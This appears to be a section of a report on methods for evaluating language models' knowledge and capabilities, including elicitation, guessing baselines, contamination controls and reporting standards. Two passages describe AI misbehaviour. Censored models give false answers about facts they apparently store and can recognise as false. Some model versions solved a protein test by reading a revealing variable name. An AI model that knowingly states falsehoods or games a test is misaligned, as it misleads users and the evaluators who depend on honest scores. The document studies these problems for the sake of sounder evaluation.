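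*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum essay, reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The essay accepts that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but argues that Meta's tests had not shown this. To help avoid such mistakes, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, advised testers to separate failures that are easy to fix from real limits on what a model can do.

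Even a well-elicited knowledge score covers only part of the risk. *FUSE* (2026) separately measures a model's knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the harm in its responses, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to give them, or refuse most requests but give harmful answers to the rest.

### Facts that a model withholds

A model can also give false answers about facts it has stored. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Chinese models on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. A grader recorded refusals separately and checked whether the other responses stated, omitted or contradicted each fact.

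Over ten responses to each question, one Qwen3 model gave 26 per cent of the facts. After training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, it gave 73 per cent. That training contained none of the facts, so the model must have stored most of them already or been able to guess them. Some facts are guessable, such as that candles symbolise remembrance, and fuller answers have more chances to mention a fact. But guessing is a poor explanation for more specific facts, such as the image of "Tank Man".

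The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own responses as if another model had written them, it classified them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. A closed-book test would count the original answers as wrong, which is appropriate for judging what users get but underestimates what the model has stored.

Casademunt and colleagues selected the questions that one of the models had answered least accurately, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary questions about China. None of their techniques eliminated false answers, so 73 per cent may still underestimate what the model had stored.

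Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, studied a case in which the knowledge is more likely to be missing. They asked models which conditions a drug treats and which conditions make it unsafe to take. In one test, each question had five possible conditions and the option "Not enough information to tell". These are the results for the safety questions:

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among those answered (%) |
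|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.1 | 71.4 | 0.5 | 28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.0 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1 | 24.2 | 50.7 | 51 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 19.7 | 67.5 | 39 |

Granite's accuracy is less than half that of the smallest model, but it declined two-thirds of the questions. Picking one of the five conditions at random instead of declining would have raised its expected accuracy to about 26 per cent. Most of the gap therefore reflects how often the models guessed instead of declining. The difference between a wrong answer and a declined one matters a great deal for a patient.

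In another test, Qwen2.5 models answered multiple-choice questions without the option to decline. On safety questions, they scored between 22 and 27 per cent at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Guessing would give 20 per cent. On questions about what drugs treat, scores rose from 31.5 per cent for the smallest model to 49.8 per cent for the largest. Rayeed and colleagues point out that multiple choice usually gives an upper bound on recall, so scores near chance are better evidence of missing knowledge than failures on open questions.

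They attribute the gap to what people write about drugs. Wikipedia articles named 20.3 per cent of the conditions that the drugs treat and only 9.8 per cent of those that make them unsafe. This can't fully explain the gap, because even on facts that Wikipedia names, the largest model scored 84.2 per cent for treatments and 40.0 per cent for safety. The test compared the probabilities of the options without letting the models reason first, so some of the remaining gap could be a failure of recall.

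### Credit for knowledge that is not there

More generous tests bring the opposite risk, which is largest when a model can choose from a few options. Suppose a test has *m* options and a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy *A*, and the value of *s* that this implies, are

$$A = s + \frac{1-s}{m}, \qquad s = \frac{mA-1}{m-1}$$

After correcting for random guessing among four options, Beam's score of 62.4 per cent implies that it knew about 50 per cent of the answers, and GLM-5.3's 78.2 per cent implies about 71 per cent. Those estimates are probably too high, because a model that can rule out two implausible options will guess correctly half the time.

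For open questions, or questions with a list of permitted names, the equivalent check is a *majority-answer baseline*, the score from always giving a relation's most common answer. Testers should report it separately for each relation and calculate it using the same number of guesses as the model is allowed.

A tester can check the whole procedure by inventing people, assigning them birthplaces in the same proportions as the real people's, and asking about them in the same way. No model can have stored these facts, so any credit belongs in *f*, the points gained through guessing or error. The never-trained model's 62.2 per cent in *Leak@k* comes from this kind of control and shows the combined effect of 128 attempts and an imperfect scorer.

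Word-overlap scores are especially inflated when gold answers are full sentences. In another example from *Leak@k*, the question asks only for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The gold answer repeats the birthplace and date before giving the name, Moshe Ben-David. A response that repeats these details but gives the wrong name, Amos Golan, gets a token F1 of 0.69.

*Shuffled answers* can detect this kind of false credit. The tester scores each response against the gold answer to a different question about the same relation. Any match is false credit unless the two questions share that answer. Rayeed and colleagues used a similar control when they searched texts about drugs for disease names. Unrelated diseases matched about 1 per cent of the time in Wikipedia articles and 2 to 3 per cent in drug labels, which are much longer.

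Testers can also shuffle the options in a multiple-choice test to see whether a model has learned the answer or only the layout of the question. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) retrained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on four option orders and kept the reverse order for testing. In this setup, unlearning left recoverable knowledge on one of two benchmarks, and the ordinary measure of forgetting could not detect it.

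*Held-out facts*, such as events after a model's training data ends, serve the same purpose as invented entities. A related control uses new questions to check whether a model has already seen a test. After Astra scored 100 per cent on a public security benchmark, OpenAI suspected that earlier exposure to the test had inflated the score. It also tested Astra on a version containing only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended.

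Other clues can be harder to notice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some biology tests using simple features such as the length of a genetic sequence. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because a variable name in the test software revealed that only one candidate was correct, which some versions of the model detected.

### What a report should state

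*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, without details of the elicitation, is really a claim about one test set-up. To compare two closed-book scores, readers need at least the following:

| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full wording and language, how the testers chose it, and what it tells the model about guessing |
| Examples | How many there were, where they came from and whether they shared the question's relation |
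| Answer limits | Any length limit, required format, answer options or list of permitted names |
| Thinking | The setting and token limit, and whether the model reasoned in its answer with thinking off |
| Samples | The number of answers, the sampling settings and how the score combines them |
| Grader | The matching rule, or the grading model and its prompt, with error rates for both correct and wrong answers |
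| Declined answers | The numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers, and how the score treats each |

The report should also name the exact version of the model, state whether its safeguards were active and give the results of any controls. For claims that a model has forgotten something, Lizzo and Heck recommend listing the ways testers tried to recover it.

The number of samples means little without the rule for combining them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that one developer reported success within 12 attempts for cyber tasks, often used a single attempt for self-improvement tasks, and took the consensus of 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. It has a 97 per cent chance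 of being right at least once in 32 attempts, but the most common of the 32 answers will almost certainly be wrong.

When a score is adjusted, readers also need the original figure. OpenAI reports both for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions that tends to reward longer responses. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol has a length-adjusted score of 55.0, an unadjusted score of 52.1 and an average response length of 1,514 characters.
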